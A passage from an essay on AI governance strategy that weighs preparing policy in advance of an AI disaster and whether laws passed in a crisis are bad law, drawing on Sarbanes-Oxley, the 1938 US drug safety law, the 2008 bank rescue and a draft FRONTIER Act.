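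There is also a moral objection to hoping for a disaster. It would hurt real people, and advocates whose plan depends on one have less reason to prevent it. But advocates can prepare for a disaster without hoping for it, as fire brigades do. A fair test is whether the work would be worth doing even if the disaster never came. Incident reporting easily meets this test, because companies and officials can learn from small failures.

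Waiting for a disaster could also take too long. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, as chips spread, algorithms improve and somebody releases a dangerous model. Officials might not know when they had passed that point. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that legal safeguards can take years to establish. Uncertainty about when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI is a reason to adopt the less burdensome measures early.

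### Whether law made in a crisis is bad law

If crises produce bad laws, preparing for one might only help people pass bad laws faster. The best-known version of this criticism concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed almost unanimously after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had ignored research suggesting several of the act's rules would not work.

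Later evidence was more favorable to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though not decisive. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and found that the law had survived almost intact. Its costs were high at first, especially for small companies, but fell over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not firmly establish that the act was the cause or show whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

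Some laws passed in response to crises have been clear successes. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had mixed with a poisonous solvent and not tested for safety. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Reformers had been working on a bill since 1933, and the resulting act is still the basis of American drug regulation.

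Even a hurried debate can improve a bad draft. The Treasury's three-page proposal for the 2008 bank rescue would have stopped courts from reviewing the treasury secretary's decisions. Within two weeks, Congress had restored court review and added an oversight panel. But the proposal still shaped the negotiation, as gabsherm points out, so whoever writes the first draft has a great deal of influence.

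These cases suggest that a bill benefits from critics who have time to read it. They don't show that crisis laws are worse on average than others, or that Congress usually reverses them, because they are individual cases and people tend to remember the worst and best laws. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act did have critics with time to read it. It would have required independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If Congress had first seen the draft after a deadly attack, the argument over state laws might have come only after the bill had passed.
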